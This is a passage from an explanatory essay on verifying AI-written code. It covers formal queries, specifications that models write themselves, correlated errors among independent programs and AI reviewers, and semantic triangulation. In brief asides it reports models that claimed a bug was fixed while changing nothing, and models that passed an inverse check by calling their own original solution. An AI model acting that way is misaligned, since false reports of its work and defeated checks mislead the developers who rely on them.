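The person who asked for a change knows best what they meant, but people leave things out and often can't read formal specifications. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system designed to address both problems. It checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. Its specifications, called formal queries, look like short English commands with a fixed meaning, such as "install zsh". A knowledge base supplies technical details, such as what each operating system calls a software package, so the user doesn't have to know them.

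If the query is faithful but incomplete, every program the user would accept satisfies it, but so do some unwanted programs. A verifier can test whether a program satisfies the query, but only the user can say whether the program is acceptable. Astrogator therefore lists what the program assumes or does beyond the query. For example, a program that downloads code with the tool git might assume that git is already installed, or it might install git first. In the design, the user approves or rejects these choices.

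The verifier, Astrogator, was tested on 1,260 programs that six older language models wrote for 21 tasks. According to the researchers' tests, 334 programs were right. Astrogator accepted 277 of them (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 wrong ones (92%). Of the 70 wrong programs it accepted, 61 would have worked under some extra assumption. Most of these 61 came from one task, copying a file from one place to another on the remote machine. None of the 60 programs for that task was right, yet Astrogator accepted 49. Those 49 copied the file from the controlling computer instead, which gives the right result only if that computer has a file with the right contents.

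About 80% of the programs that Astrogator accepted were correct. If users had caught all 61 bad assumptions, the figure would have been 97%. But Councilman and colleagues didn't ask any users, and they wrote the queries themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would read the list of assumptions and object to the bad ones. Given how badly programmers judged assertions in the study described earlier, some users would probably approve assumptions they hadn't understood.

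Astrogator accepted another seven wrong programs because the queries had no "otherwise" case. One task was to create a file if it didn't already exist, and some programs overwrote the file every time. Another was to restart a computer if necessary, and some programs always restarted it. Astrogator treated the overwriting and restarting as permitted extras. A frame condition ("nothing else changes") would have ruled them out, but it would also have ruled out the helpful program that installs git first.

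### Documents, tests and earlier versions

The people who wanted a feature may have left the company, but their discussions often survive. A written rule is worth looking for because Claude Mythos 5 found many more logic bugs when researchers told it which rule the code broke. O'Reilly published an example from the developer of Quality Playbook, an open-source tool that has a model gather requirements before it looks for bugs.

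The example concerns Gson, Google's Java library for JSON, a text format that pairs keys with values. From four GitHub issue threads, some dating back to 2016, the tool derived requirements for how Gson should handle null, the value that means "nothing". It then found that Gson silently accepted a repeated key if the first value was null, as in {"a": null, "a": 5}. The tool wrote a failing test, changed the code and confirmed that the test passed. The tool's developer read the code and the fix before submitting them, and the Gson project merged the fix.

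A reviewer who saw Gson reject other repeated keys could have guessed the rule, so the developer may go too far in suggesting that analysis of the code alone might never have found this bug. The Gson case is also a single success chosen by the tool's own developer, who doesn't report how many requirements the tool got wrong. Issue threads contain misunderstandings and proposals the maintainers rejected, and a model can easily mistake a request for a decision.

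Documents are most useful when they record what must never happen. The same article describes a web service that lets any logged-in user delete anyone else's data. Everything a reviewer says about the code could be true, and the code could look clean, because the flaw is a missing rule that only administrators may delete data.

Tests are convenient because they already run and, in many projects, a person chose the expected results. They can be both too strict and too lenient. A test that expects a bill to be split 34, 33, 33 would reject 33, 33, 34 even if nobody cares who gets the extra cent, and it doesn't check any other bill. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared model-written patches with the human versions of 212 commits and found that a high pass rate didn't guarantee correct code. In some cases the model had changed nothing, although its response confidently described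 the bug as fixed. A test suite from before the bug report may well accept such a patch, since nobody had thought to test for the bug.

For a refactoring, the earlier version of the code is the best reference, because it gives an answer for every input. It also preserves every old mistake. If a developer repairs split so that it no longer loses a cent, the new version ought to differ from the old one. The old version can still serve as a reference for the bills that it handled correctly:

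old ~ new : same total ∧ same n ∧ n divides total ⇒ same shares

This relational claim is true of the repaired split, so the repair didn't change the result for any bill that already divided evenly. The correct way to split 100 cents among three people has to come from another source. *AI for Program Verification* (Cadar and Roychoudhury, 2025) proposes that models update an old specification by inferring the purpose of each change from documents and discussions. This is a research plan and has no results yet.

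### When a model writes the specification

A model can read all of these sources in minutes and write a specification for code that never had one. When the sources don't specify a behaviour, the model tends to assume whatever is usual. When Councilman and colleagues asked for a program to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b", all six models assumed that the file was on the controlling computer, but the researchers meant a file on the remote machine.

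Tolmach and Klaus describe a more elaborate case from the SysMoBench project. Its team asked Claude for a formal description of how etcd, a distributed database, implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude essentially returned the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Specifications from the leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the real code. Similarly, a model asked about split could write down a common rule for dividing bills, regardless of the rule this company uses.

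Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, test models on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model turns an English request into a specification without help, writes the code, and submits both to a verifier. To succeed, its specification must also be strong enough, by the rule of consequence, to cover every item on a hidden list of obligations that people prepared. The researchers conclude that specifications remain a major bottleneck, and that more sophisticated ones don't necessarily lead to more successful proofs.

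Suppose one model writes the function `split`, its specification and the review. It takes "fairly" to mean "equally" and forgets the remainder. The code gives everyone 33 cents, the specification requires every share to equal `total div n`, the proof succeeds, and the model approves. This agreement is almost no evidence that the code does what was intended, because the code, specification and review all rest on the same misreading.

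Dai and colleagues found that a model can repeat its program's mistake when it writes the postcondition in a new session. One programming task required choosing at least as many black balls as white ones. The model's program always chose equal numbers, and the postcondition repeated the faulty calculation, so the program satisfied it.

### How often independent authors share a mistake

An obvious remedy is to use different authors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides each result. This works best if the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random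 tests before it entered the experiment.

On a further million tests, the programs did very well individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed on each of two tests. Every shared fault the researchers had found by then appeared in programs from both universities.

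Some of the shared faults were mistakes in mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding makes the two comparisons give different answers in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier project had debugged. Programmers can therefore make the same errors even when the requirement is clear, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

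*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. On the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

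The researchers' own analysis does not support their claim that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. The main shared fault was again in geometry. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many found the circle that passes through all three, which is much too big when the points form a long, flat triangle. Only a smaller group of faults, which concerned how to compare angles, came from an ambiguity in the specification.

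Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. One very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

For two reviewers, a short formula shows what is at stake. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each wrongly approves a faulty change, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both approve it is

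p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of faulty changes and their errors are independent, both approve the same faulty change 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%, but halving one reviewer's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 2.9%.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company that wants a second AI reviewer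 should probably look for accuracy first, then a different vendor.

Adding more reviewers also helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By a standard formula, nine votes with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong together on about 5% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent.

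Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give a third, but some agreement above that is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two accurate models may still approve fewer faulty changes together, because each makes fewer errors, but their agreement is weaker evidence about the errors that remain. Of these measurements, only those on the radar programs involve code, and the figures for code review could be quite different.

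Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. In the remaining errors, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a confident right answer.

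### Asking for the inverse

Dai and colleagues try to make the errors less alike. In their method, semantic triangulation, a model solves the original problem and a transformed one that needs a different algorithm. The two problems must be linked so that each solution to one, right or wrong, matches exactly one kind of solution to the other. If separately written solutions to the two problems match, both are probably right.

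For split, the transformed problem could be to recover the total from the shares. The natural solution adds them up. For 100 cents and three people, the first version of split returns 33, 33, 33, which adds up to 99, so the two solutions disagree. A model that drops the remainder when dividing can't repeat that mistake when adding, because addition leaves no remainder.

A postcondition lacks the exact match between solutions. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to fill in the blanks of a string so that it contains a second string's letters in order. GPT-4o wrote a correct program only 7% of the time and made the same mistake 23% of the time, so a vote would choose the wrong program. In 73% of attempts, it wrote a postcondition that accepted both the correct and the wrong program, while triangulation picked out the correct one.

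Dai and colleagues tested the method on 175 contest problems with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A match raised the chance that a program was right by about 16 percentage points more than the best alternative did. With GPT-4o, the method used three to five times as many tokens as simple voting. About a third of the method's failures were wrong programs that passed, and in half of those the errors still matched. Often the model had solved the inverse problem by calling its own solution to the original, which defeats the purpose of the check. Most of the other failures happened because the transformed problem was too hard. All three models are old now, and newer ones might solve the harder problems but also make more similar mistakes.

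Triangulation can't determine what someone intended but never wrote down, and the researchers assume every description is unambiguous. If a model interprets "fairly" to mean that the company keeps the leftover cents, three shares of 33 cents could have come from a total of 99, 100 or 101 cents. A good solution to the inverse problem returns all three totals, which matches program C. Programs A and B also match their own inverses. The method can detect when a model fails to implement its interpretation of the request, but the billing team still has to choose the interpretation.

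The inverse is also a good test of a reviewer. One could ask which totals give three people 33 cents each and compare the answer with what the code does.

### Whether cheap proofs can replace review

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification mainstream. As an example of how much work proofs had required, he gave seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, whose proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. If models can write such proofs with little effort, he would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than have people review it. Developers could then ignore the code, as they already ignore the machine code a compiler produces. The hard part would be writing the specification, though he thought models could help with it and the risk of translation errors was manageable.

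The VeriContest and crash-freedom proofs showed that his prediction about the cost came true sooner than he expected. But proof hasn't generally replaced human review, and GitHub and PyTorch don't require it for the AI approvals they now accept.

The comparison with a compiler is weaker than it looks, because a compiler starts from a language whose rules define what correct machine code is, while no such rules define "divide the bill fairly". Kleppmann also compared writing a specification with the much slower task of writing a proof by hand. For current models, it is more relevant to compare it with writing the program, and on VeriContest GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs far more often than acceptable specifications. That supports his view that specification is the bottleneck, and makes the risk look less manageable, at least when nobody reads the specifications.

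Tolmach and Klaus use seL4 to argue that a proof covers only its own model and specification. They say experts worked on the specification for years before any proof mattered. For example, before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several threads is correct, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived and what happens if memory runs out.

They are plainly right as a matter of logic, so the useful question is how much a given proof leaves uncovered. The gap between the model and the code has narrowed since they wrote in September 2026, because October's crash-freedom proofs don't need a hand-made copy of the program. The gap between the specification and the intention hasn't narrowed in the same way. Proofs of crash freedom avoid this second gap because hardly anyone wants a crash, but proofs about a rule for leftover cents can't avoid it.

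Their best example of that gap is the false statement "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45. A model translated the statement into Lean and made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false statement became provable. A verifier would accept the proof, and only someone who read the theorem would notice the problem.

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, is a classic attack on program verification. It argues that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, not just because a proof exists. It claims that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this, so they would never earn the same trust.

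They were right that nobody would read the proofs, but a proof assistant's kernel now checks them, and many people have examined and used that kernel. The objection still applies to what the kernel can't check, such as the specifications and processor description behind the Signal proofs.

Specifications do benefit from the process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. Other people found the flaws in CLEVER's reference specifications when they tried to prove programs against them, and the Gson requirements came from years of argument among the library's users. A specification that one model writes for one pull request gets no such scrutiny unless someone arranges it. For split, that would be easy, because the rule for leftover cents fits on one line and the billing team can read it and object without knowing formal logic.
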